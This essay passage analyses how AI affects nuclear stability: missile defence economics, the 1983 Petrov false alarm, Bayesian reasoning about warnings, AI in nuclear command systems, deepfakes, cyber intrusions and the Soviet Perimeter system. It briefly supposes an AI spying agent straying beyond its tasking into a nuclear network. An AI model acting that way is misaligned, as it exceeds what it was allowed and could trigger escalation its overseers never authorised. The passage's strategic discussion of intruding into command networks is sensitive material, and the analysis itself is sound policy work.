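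The cost of this race depends on survivability. Glenn Kent found that an attacker could overwhelm defences for less than they cost, but that advantage shrinks if most of the attacker's new warheads would be destroyed before launch. When only 10 per cent survive, a country has to build 10 warheads to offset one successful interceptor. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* reports CBO's price for a field of 60 ground-based interceptors as about $15 billion, plus $410 million a year to run it. Over 20 years, that comes to about $390 million per interceptor. If each interceptor stopped one warhead and 10 per cent of the other country's warheads survived, that country would spend less than the defender only if each new warhead, with its share of missiles and launchers, cost under $39 million. If half survived, the limit would rise to about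 $190 million. Hiding its forces better would therefore also make the arms race more affordable for that country. If stopping one warhead took several interceptors, both limits would be several times higher.

The interceptors in orbit are much worse value. At 60 per cent of $1.2 trillion, they would cost about $70 billion for each missile the fleet could engage at one time. Even if the hardware cost a tenth as much, the figure would still be about $7 billion, probably far more than a missile would cost to build.

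Missile defence can also improve stability if it protects a country's leaders and command centres without shielding its cities from retaliation. The first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to deter a "decapitation" strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* speculates that this stage might consist of the existing interceptors plus shorter-range batteries around Washington and the headquarters of US Strategic Command. The batteries would do little to protect New York or Los Angeles from Russian or Chinese retaliation, but they would make American leaders less afraid of losing control in the first minutes of a war, and so give them less reason to fire early.

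That is a good argument for the first stage, but it may not reassure Moscow or Beijing. The Pentagon has announced a much larger shield for 2035, which could use the same satellites and command network. The Pentagon also keeps the design secret to keep adversaries from exploiting it, so Russian and Chinese planners have to guess how well it will work.

### Is AI behind the new build-ups?

China had about 600 warheads in the mid-2020s, and the US Defense Department has projected that it will have about 1,500 by 2035. With the shares used above, that growth would raise the number of Chinese warheads that got through from 12 to 30. But the expansion was under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as the projection. Independent analysts had found hundreds of new missile silos in satellite images in 2021. Beijing insists that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum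 its security requires. Outside analysts usually attribute the growth to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, a possible war over Taiwan, and a desire for great-power status. Fear that AI would expose missile trucks could also be a reason to build silos, but any of these other motives could explain them too.

The link between missile defence and new weapons is clearer in Russia. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 appear to have contributed to Russian work on weapons that interceptors cannot stop. One is Poseidon, a fast, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 along with a nuclear-powered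 cruise missile and the Sarmat, the heavy missile that Geist and Lohn link to fears for Russia's mobile launchers. Poseidon needs automation to navigate, so AI may help Russia counter missile defence even though AI did not create the motive.

American officials then cited such weapons as a reason for more missile defence. In his order of January 2025, quoted by Hernandez (2026) in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T*, Trump justified the shield by citing rivals' missile defences and new delivery systems. Each country can truthfully say that it is responding to the other, and they could have reached this point without any advance in AI.

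New START also failed for older reasons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have been free to add warheads to missiles that are not fully loaded, which is much quicker than building new missiles. Adding warheads would reverse the move towards fewer per missile that Bush and Gorbachev promised in 1990.

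No successor treaty has followed. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, writes that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their forces to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, by deploying both more long-range weapons and smaller ones for regional wars. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that American budget documents from November 2026 mention a new nuclear bomb, the B94, which experts expect to be for buried targets. Kimball worries a great deal about AI, but he describes it as entering an arms competition that was already under way.

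Others expect AI to have more influence in future. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that constant uncertainty about who can find whose weapons may encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying. It also suggests that Golden Dome could lead rivals to automate parts of their retaliation. Fearon thinks that AI could lead to missile defences or targeting systems that set off more nuclear arms racing. These predictions are reasonable, but they do not explain the silos China was digging in 2021 or the torpedo Russia unveiled in 2018.

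AI may already matter in a more indirect way. If people cannot manage thousands of interceptors in the few minutes available, a shield on the scale of Trump's order would be impossible without extensive automation. AI would then be part of what made Golden Dome worth attempting, even though nobody started the programme because of AI. It would also be part of the reason for any warheads Russia and China built in response. So far, this effect is hard to separate from the two countries' reaction to the interceptors themselves, which they would fear whatever software controlled them.

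### Could a large lead in AI undo a rival's deterrent?

Some analysts expect AI to do much more than speed up an existing arms race. The Foundation for American Innovation forecasts that hardware costs will fall, and argues that this would let a country with a large lead quickly build what it needs for a disarming strike. A rival that could not respond in time would be at the mercy of the attacker's remaining weapons and have to surrender.

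*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI has made progress in undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of new science, before the last of 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. The United States designs submarines to serve for decades, on the assumption that the science of finding them will advance at a familiar pace. The scenario is not a forecast, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in AI being seen as important. But it points to a weakness in the usual reply that for every new sensor there will be a new way to hide, because the new way to hide may arrive 15 years too late.

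A country with a lead in science still has to turn it into a lead in weapons. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design has to pass through factories, supply chains and military training, and that each stage involves many people with conflicting interests. In late 2026, for example, Golden Dome's managers said they had a defined architecture, but one of the main threats to the programme was a dispute over which budget procedure should be used to fund it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depended mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. AI may speed up factories more than legislatures, so a country that wanted to exploit its lead would have to overcome political delays as well as technical ones.

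Fearon also doubts that a disarming strike could ever be reliable enough, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike has 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, the strike has a 37 per cent chance of success. At 99.99 per cent per step, the chance rises to 90 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a step fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. More intelligent software cannot supply these trials if the enemy never reveals how its forces behave in wartime.

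Attackers can reduce this problem by testing parts of the operation separately and sending spare weapons, so that a single failure need not ruin the strike. The argument is still very strong against a planned attack in peacetime, but it is weaker in a severe crisis, as with strikes on missile trucks. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, adds that leaders may act on an advantage they only believe exists.

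Randomisation also limits what AI can predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no computer can predict the choice better than chance. Fearon applies this idea to missiles that change course unpredictably, and it works equally well for trucks and submarines. But once a launcher has turned, a satellite overhead can still detect where it went. Random movement is therefore most useful against an enemy whose sensors have gaps or whose weapons take a long time to arrive.

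An enemy might try to disable the command system instead of the missiles. Fearon suggests air-gapping it, which means keeping its computers physically separate from outside networks. That would make an attack much harder, but not impossible. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into an isolated plant on portable drives. Submarines and mobile launchers also have to receive orders by radio. Fearon guesses that strong encryption and printed code tables could protect these links.

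His argument that a communications failure would probably be temporary is more persuasive. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered. It would also have to wonder whether its own systems were secure. The task force preparing Golden Dome for operations planned to have only the system's first layer of cyber protection in place by the end of 2026. A government that suspected that hackers had got into its missile defences would be unwise to start a war that depended on them.

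Even a perfect missile shield would not make a country safe, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Fearon suggests that a desperate rival could smuggle small devices into the country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. A country without advanced AI could do several of these things, which seriously weakens the claim that it would have no time to respond.

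It is also the part of Fearon's argument that should worry people most. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be hard to guard or withdraw. If the police found it, the discovery could start the war that the bomb was supposed to prevent. Treaties ban nuclear weapons in some of the other hiding places he mentions, such as the seabed and remote orbits. Mutual vulnerability might survive, but the countries could be in more danger than they were with missiles in silos and submarines.

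Fearon accepts much of this, though he rejects the idea that a lead in AI brings nuclear dominance. He grants that AI could make a first strike against a country's existing forces more likely to succeed, and that the country's efforts to restore its deterrent could be dangerous as well as expensive. He thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely, and worries more about a severe crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike.

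The two sides also disagree about how much retaliation is enough. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win with far fewer weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes an American invasion extremely dangerous. By this standard, a country that can still land 10 warheads after a first strike has kept its deterrent. If its own planners insist on 50, they will keep building missiles, and the enemy will see the buildup without knowing the reason for it.

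## The 1983 false alarm, and AI in warning and command systems

A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can still start a nuclear war by mistake if its leaders believe a false report of an attack. Computers have produced several such reports since the 1970s. These false alarms threaten crisis stability. In the F/S model, an alarm can raise p, the leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack, from almost nothing to near certainty within minutes. AI could make false alarms rarer, but it could also make people more willing to believe the ones that remain.

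### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a secret control centre near Moscow, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, had reported a missile taking off from the United States. Within minutes it reported four more, and the message changed to "missile strike". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer had rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

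The alarm came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, suspecting it of spying. The United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000).

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, had to decide whether to report an attack to the Soviet leadership. No rule limited how long he could think, but every second he took left the leadership with less time. Under the protocol, he was supposed to rely on the computer readouts, but he had several reasons to doubt them. Five missiles seemed far too few for anyone starting a nuclear war. The alert had also passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. Soviet radar operators had seen nothing, though this proved little at first, since ground radars pick up a missile only well after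 its launch.

He also knew the software unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as the deputy head of a department of "combat algorithms" who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later said he had been only 50 per cent sure. He waited 23 minutes to learn that no missiles were coming. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

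The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls the 1983 false alarm the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly causing nuclear war, and thinks war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is probably too strong. The analyst Pavel Podvig, in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), a post on his website Russian strategic nuclear forces, objects that this story assumes a Soviet policy of launch on warning. The Soviet Union had mainly built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, said the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation in any case. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, also judged that the system could detect a massive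 attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. A report of only five missiles was therefore the least trustworthy kind.

A false alarm can do harm without leading directly to a launch. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet commanders might have raised their alert level, and American intelligence might have taken that as preparation for a Soviet strike.

American officers had also faced false alarms. In November 1979 the computers at NORAD displayed a large Soviet missile attack after test data got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice made the displays show large and changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Podvig discusses the 1980 case in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian strategic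 nuclear forces, 2023) and points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that the conclusions are correct. A fault in an AI system might produce a far more believable false alarm than the 1980 chip did, since the chip's numbers made little sense as an attack.

### A computer program that measured the risk of war

Another Soviet program, VRYAN, tracked the risk of war over months and years. It dated from 1979 and was named after the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes how it assessed the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran the program on a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In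 the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government later declassified in part. It describes a slightly different calculation. VRYAN measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. KGB officers abroad had the separate job of looking for signs that NATO was preparing to strike.

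On either description, the program had a serious weakness. Its designers had to choose what to count and how much weight to give it, with no past nuclear attacks to test their choices against. An officer ordered to look for preparations for war also has good reason to report anything that might qualify. If Soviet leaders already feared an attack, the program could produce a number that reflected their fear but looked like independent evidence.

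The board found that the Soviets "were highly dependent on a computer model" during these years, and that the leadership's fear of an American first strike was real. The CIA (1997) also came to think the fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians still disagree about how dangerous the period was. The program's effect is also hard to separate from that of the hostile relations that led the KGB to build it.

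### How often is an alarm right?

The value of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 2 per cent chance of giving a false alarm in any week without an attack. In an ordinary week, the chance of a nuclear attack might be one in a million. In a million such weeks there would be about one attack and 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real.

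Now suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack in a given week is 10 per cent. Among 1,000 such weeks, 100 would bring an attack, and the system would detect 99 of them. The other 900 would bring 18 false alarms. An alarm would be right 99 times out of 117, or about 85 per cent of the time. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The table shows how the result changes if better software halves the rate of false alarms.

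| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is right, with 2% false alarms | Chance the alarm is right, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | 5% | 9% |
| One in ten | 85% | 92% |

If the chance of a false alarm were 2 per cent a week, the crews would see about one a year. At 1 per cent, they would see about one every two years, and some officers might finish a posting without seeing any. The crews would have good reason to trust the new system more, but they would also get less practice in doubting it. One in twelve alarms during the severe crisis would still be false.

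The improvement could even be dangerous. Suppose leaders would launch their missiles if they were at least 90 per cent sure of an attack. An alarm in the severe crisis makes them 85 per cent sure with the old system, so they wait, but 92 per cent sure with the new one, so they launch. False alarms now happen half as often, but each one in such a crisis leads to nuclear war. Leaders with very secure forces could avoid this by setting a higher threshold, because they would lose less by waiting.

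A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the original satellite system. If both report an attack during the severe crisis, the chance that the attack is real rises from 85 to 99.6 per cent. If the satellites report one and the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. This is the best argument for waiting, as Dvorkin thought Soviet leaders would have done, because a radar that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have come into view. It is also a reason to be careful about software that merges all the sensors into a single score, because the officer on duty may not notice that the sensors disagree unless the display also shows each one separately.

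### What AI could do in a command system

AI has many possible uses in nuclear command, and some are much riskier than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable in Washington where more than 60 specialists discussed these uses. The table covers the uses most directly relevant to a crisis.

| Task | What AI might do | What could go wrong |
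|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Recognize missile launches in data from satellites and radars | The software meets something it has never seen, such as an odd reflection |
| Intelligence fusion | Combine images, intercepted signals and reports into one picture | An early mistake spreads into every later assessment |
| Decision support | Draft plans, brief leaders and estimate how an enemy would react | Leaders take confident writing for careful judgement |
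| Communications | Route messages and find another path if a link fails | A fault or an intruder delays an order |
| Maintenance | Predict which equipment is about to fail | Repairs come too late, or crews waste time on sound equipment |

Participants thought that decision support could carry extreme risks, while research on weapons seemed safer. The Federation of American Scientists warned in its own policy suggestions that tools adopted for supporting tasks could come to be used for more sensitive decisions. For example, a command might buy software to sort satellite images and later use it to advise on whether an attack is under way, without anyone having tested it for that.

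Public accounts of how governments already use AI in this area are thin and partly contradictory. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI work, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. Five months later, participants at the Washington roundtable said that AI was already part of some NC3 components. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They add that the US military has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran.

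These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A program that guards an NC3 network against hackers is in one sense part of the system, but it does not assess whether missiles are on their way. The Iranian case may be more important, since the same analysts and software could serve in a war against a nuclear power. Promises to keep humans in control of a launch do not cover the information those humans will see on their screens.

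Horowitz expects a government's choices about AI to depend mainly on how much it trusts its second-strike force. A government confident that it could retaliate has little reason to take risks with AI, while one that fears a disarming attack may want the fastest system it can get. Russia will be a test of this. According to headlines in Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive*, Russia was apparently down to three warning satellites in March 2025, and they were "not in good shape" that December. Software cannot recover satellite data that was never collected, so Russia would have to rely more on its radars, which would give it later warning. But Dvorkin said in 2015 that Russia's satellite system did not work at all and that this frightened hardly anyone. If he was right, a large nuclear power can manage without early satellite warning, at least while relations are calm.

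### More time to think

The strongest reason to use AI for warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and assessing the launch takes ten, and sending an order takes five. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment to three minutes, they have 22. Horowitz argues that the extra time could let them think more slowly and carefully, and that people who are tired, angry or badly trained also make fatal mistakes.

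That benefit depends on leaders using the extra minutes to think. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who was in charge of US nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. A participant at the Washington roundtable argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels need time to work. A military that prizes speed may use faster analysis to demand faster decisions instead of giving leaders more time.

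AI could also reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the main opportunities. The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organization, and reports a range of views rather than a consensus. Interviewees often said that more sensors and better ways of combining their data could make warnings more reliable. Software that combines sensor data might catch a mistake like the NORAD false alarm of 1979, because comparing the displays with the original sensor data would have shown at once that they did not match.

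AI might also help leaders make decisions. One of the 32 experts observed that a leader who hears of an attack has to choose quickly from a short list of prepared options, perhaps without knowing how to adjust them. An adversary might be able to predict the choice. Shaw and colleagues suggest that language models could explore many more ways out of a conflict, including settlements that no human adviser had thought of. This would be most useful in the days before an alarm, when a government has time to check whether a proposal makes sense.

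Horowitz offers a more general reason for optimism: armed forces want their systems to work and do not like losing control of their weapons. They test equipment strictly, and doubts about whether anyone can fully test AI have already slowed its adoption in the US military. But this argument assumes that commanders can tell whether a system works, and they have almost nothing to test a nuclear warning system on.

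### Learning from attacks that never happened

A program can learn to recognize cats from millions of photographs, but no one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. A warning program would therefore have to learn from synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that other software generates. It would learn whatever the designers of the simulation believed about an attack. If they had not thought to include sunlight on high clouds, the program could have made the same mistake as Oko.

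Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models vote on whether an attack is under way. If three models each have a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.12 per cent. But if all three were trained on the same simulation, the same odd reflection may trigger a false alarm in all of them, and the rate could stay close to 2 per cent. The rule's benefit therefore depends on how much the models' mistakes differ, which is hard to measure without real attacks.

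Petrov's doubts also show why it matters that an operator can follow how a machine reached its conclusion. He knew the alert had to pass a series of checks, and he found it odd that it had passed them all. A neural network may give its operators only a conclusion and a confidence level, with no series of checks to examine. The confidence level can also be badly wrong, as it was in the US Air Force's test of missile-spotting software.

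### Why people believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1990s. In one that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated flight task. These volunteers did worse at monitoring than those who had no aid, missing events that the aid failed to point out. Some also followed its advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

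Training can help. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner and colleagues put 24 people in charge of a simulated industrial process, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always enough. Both experiments differ greatly from work in a missile-warning centre, where staff train for years and the stakes are much higher. But those staff will never see the system respond to a real attack, so they need practice with its failures even more than Bahner's volunteers.

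Horowitz thinks trust in a technology will change over its life. At first people expect too much of it and overlook its mistakes. Later, after some disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. Their expectations match its real performance only once they have experience with it. People get that experience with most technologies through frequent use, but nobody wants frequent use of nuclear warning systems, so overconfidence could last much longer there than in a hospital or a factory.

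AI may mislead leaders more easily than the officers on duty. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues worried that a president who receives a long, polished briefing may assume that experienced staff have weighed the evidence, even though a language model wrote it in seconds. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that current models were too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but that their output might reach such analysis anyway through other reports. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help to develop nuclear options. Models have improved since then, which weakens his point about reliability but makes disclosure more important, because readers are less likely to notice AI-written text.

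The war scare shows that people can also produce confident and misleading briefings. In May and August 1984, American intelligence estimates declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The advisory board later criticized the estimates for explaining away contrary facts. It recommended that analysts describe each major explanation of the evidence and rate both how likely it was to be true and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A language model could easily be made to write every report in that form, but busy leaders might prefer a single smooth answer, which it could produce just as easily.

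The board also described how Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. The American officers in charge did not respond. The board thought they were right, but that they had acted on instinct rather than informed guidance. A system that recommended an American alert in response to each enemy one would have removed the pause that kept the exercise from becoming more dangerous.

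### Fabricated voices and pictures

AI can now produce deepfakes, which are convincing fake audio and video of real people. Shanahan warns that an adversary could use them to invent statements by political or military leaders during a crisis, or use language models to write false messages for particular readers. Some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed described the president's whole information environment as a target. False reports might persuade a president that an attack had begun, that a real warning was mistaken, or that parts of the American nuclear force were unready or disloyal.

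Missile crews act on coded orders that they authenticate through secure channels, so a deepfake cannot launch a missile. It could instead affect p, the probability that officials assign to an attack before an alarm. If a fake video showed an enemy president announcing a nuclear strike, the warning centre would still need to see missiles, and officials could call the other government. The fake would do more damage if it arrived with an ambiguous alarm, because someone who already thought an attack 10 per cent likely would believe the alarm far more readily than someone who thought an attack almost impossible.

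Fakes can also discredit genuine messages. If a leader sends a recorded promise that no attack is coming, the other side may dismiss it as synthetic. According to Shaw and colleagues, Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to make it easier to insert false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it. If he is right, governments will depend more on channels they set up in advance, such as direct lines between officials who know each other. A third country or a private group could also make a fake, so the government that appears to have sent it may not have been involved.

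### Intruders in the command system

An enemy can also try to break into NC3. Intelligence services have strong reasons to do this in peacetime, for instance to learn how a rival would recognize an attack or pass on an order. But an intruder who wants to disable the network in a war needs much the same access as one who only wants to read its messages, so defenders who find an intruder have to guess the purpose. The intruder's government may not have decided yet, and may later use access it gained for spying to disable the network.

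Many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country preparing for a conventional war might break into an enemy's communications network to slow its aircraft and ships, and the enemy might conclude that the real target was its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The calculation for alarms also applies to finding an intruder in a network. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a severe crisis the chance of a nuclear attack that week is 10 per cent. If defenders have a 5 per cent chance of finding an intruder in a week without an attack and a 50 per cent chance in a week that leads to one, a discovery raises the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to about 53 per cent. Leaders whose threshold for striking first is 40 per cent would have reason to do so, though the intruder might be a spy who had been in the network for years.

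AI has become much better at finding flaws in software and at carrying out long tasks without help, so intelligence services can attempt more intrusions, more quickly and with fewer skilled people. Shanahan says that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of a successful intrusion in a year, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. If AI doubled the chance for each system, the chance of at least one would rise to 87 per cent.

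More frequent intrusions would make each discovery less informative. In the crisis example, suppose routine spying becomes so common that defenders have a 25 per cent chance of finding an intruder in a week without an attack, and a 60 per cent chance in a week that leads to one. A discovery would then raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 10 to 21 per cent. But this would reassure only leaders who knew how common such intrusions were and could reason calmly about them. A president who first learned during a crisis that foreign software was inside the nuclear command system would probably not be reassured.

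AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, add further uncertainty. Shanahan warns that their behaviour can become difficult to predict or control. An agent sent by a government to spy on an ordinary military network might follow a connection into a nuclear one. The other side would have no obvious way to know that nobody had ordered this, and the government responsible might learn of it only when it received a complaint.

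An intrusion can cause trouble without disabling the whole system. One of the experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed described "digital decimation", a campaign that takes years to prepare and cuts an enemy's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more when the attacker activates it. A country that could still use 450 of its 500 warheads would remain a very dangerous opponent, so the direct loss would not make a first strike against it attractive. The doubt could be worse than the loss, because a government that found one such campaign would wonder how many others it had missed, and might prefer to launch on warning while it was still sure that its orders would get through.

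The oldest protection is to isolate, or air-gap, the most important computers. More capable AI does not by itself connect an isolated computer to a network, but these computers still need software updates, spare parts and people, so the isolation is never complete. Leaders also depend on much more than these computers. According to Shanahan, a staggering number of other networks, sensors and weapons feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it. The United States is now modernizing its NC3, and some proposals would bring commercial systems into it.

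Isolating the systems does even less to protect the staff. Shaw and colleagues point out that phones and online services leave a trail of data about the people who run nuclear forces. An adversary could use it to identify, deceive or distract many of them at once, without touching the systems themselves.

AI can also search for weaknesses for defenders. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the uses with clearer benefits and more manageable failures, and the NC3 cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention is a start. Defenders know their own networks and can examine them all year round. If AI helped them cut the yearly chance of an intrusion from 1 to 0.25 per cent for each of the 100 systems, the chance of at least one intrusion a year would fall from 63 to 22 per cent. But defenders have to test every repair before installing it in equipment that must never stop working,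 and an intruder can use a newly found flaw in the meantime.

Better defences could also cause false alarms during a crisis. If a government turned a new detection tool on its networks at such a time, it might discover ten old intrusions in a week and mistake them for the start of an attack. A defensive program that automatically cut off a suspicious link could silence a radar or a command post, which is what the people at the other end would expect to see in the first minutes of a war. Defenders can avoid some of these false alarms by searching hardest in quiet periods, when a discovery is more likely to lead to a diplomatic protest than to a nuclear alert, and by requiring a person to approve any disconnection from the warning network.

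## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and its possible successors

A country with hundreds of well-hidden missiles could still fail to retaliate if the first enemy warheads killed everyone with the authority to order a launch. The Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, to guard against such a decapitation strike. Perimeter is older than modern AI, but two American deterrence specialists have proposed a successor that would use it. Two political scientists have also tested whether automated nuclear threats would make a rival back down.

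David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Kataev's remarks appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon.

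### How Perimeter is supposed to work

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. The American analyst Bruce Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, revealed that this was a rehearsal of Perimeter. The first missile relayed a launch order by radio to the second, which was waiting in Kazakhstan. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. By his account, Perimeter would work like this in a real crisis:

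1. The General Staff, the top military command, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the bunker to act on its own.
2. Equipment at the bunker checks whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both are true, the equipment puts together a launch order, and a buried antenna sends it to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
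4. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The missiles below launch without any action by their crews.

Blair described everything as automatic except some mechanical procedures that a small team in the bunker carries out. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Russian command system, describes a larger human role. The head of state must authorize this kind of retaliation in advance, and officers at a surviving command centre then order the launch of the command rockets. According to the study, the designers originally planned an automatic mode, in which the rockets would take off unless someone sent a stop order in time, but dropped it because they feared that nobody might be able to stop the launch.

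Former Soviet officials contradict each other about the automatic trigger.

| Witness | Background | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It was in place and needed nobody to push a button, but would be switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed it | The chief of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice, so it was never built |
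| Andrian Danilevich | Retired colonel-general | The Soviet Union explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work |

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the trigger had been deployed. But Korobushin's account is harder to trust because Surikov names him as the man who stopped the project. Korobushin also had a reason to make the system sound formidable, since he was telling an American interviewer that US plans to attack the Soviet leadership would have been futile.

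The published accounts are less independent than they look. The study of the command system relies heavily on Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer. Yarynich was also the main source for a widely read 2009 Wired article, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The evidence for the command rockets is strong, since American intelligence observed the test, but the evidence for a launch without any human decision is weak. Accounts of the crew also vary. Hoffman described three or four duty officers in a buried globe, while a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man in a bunker.

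### How it could prevent a war

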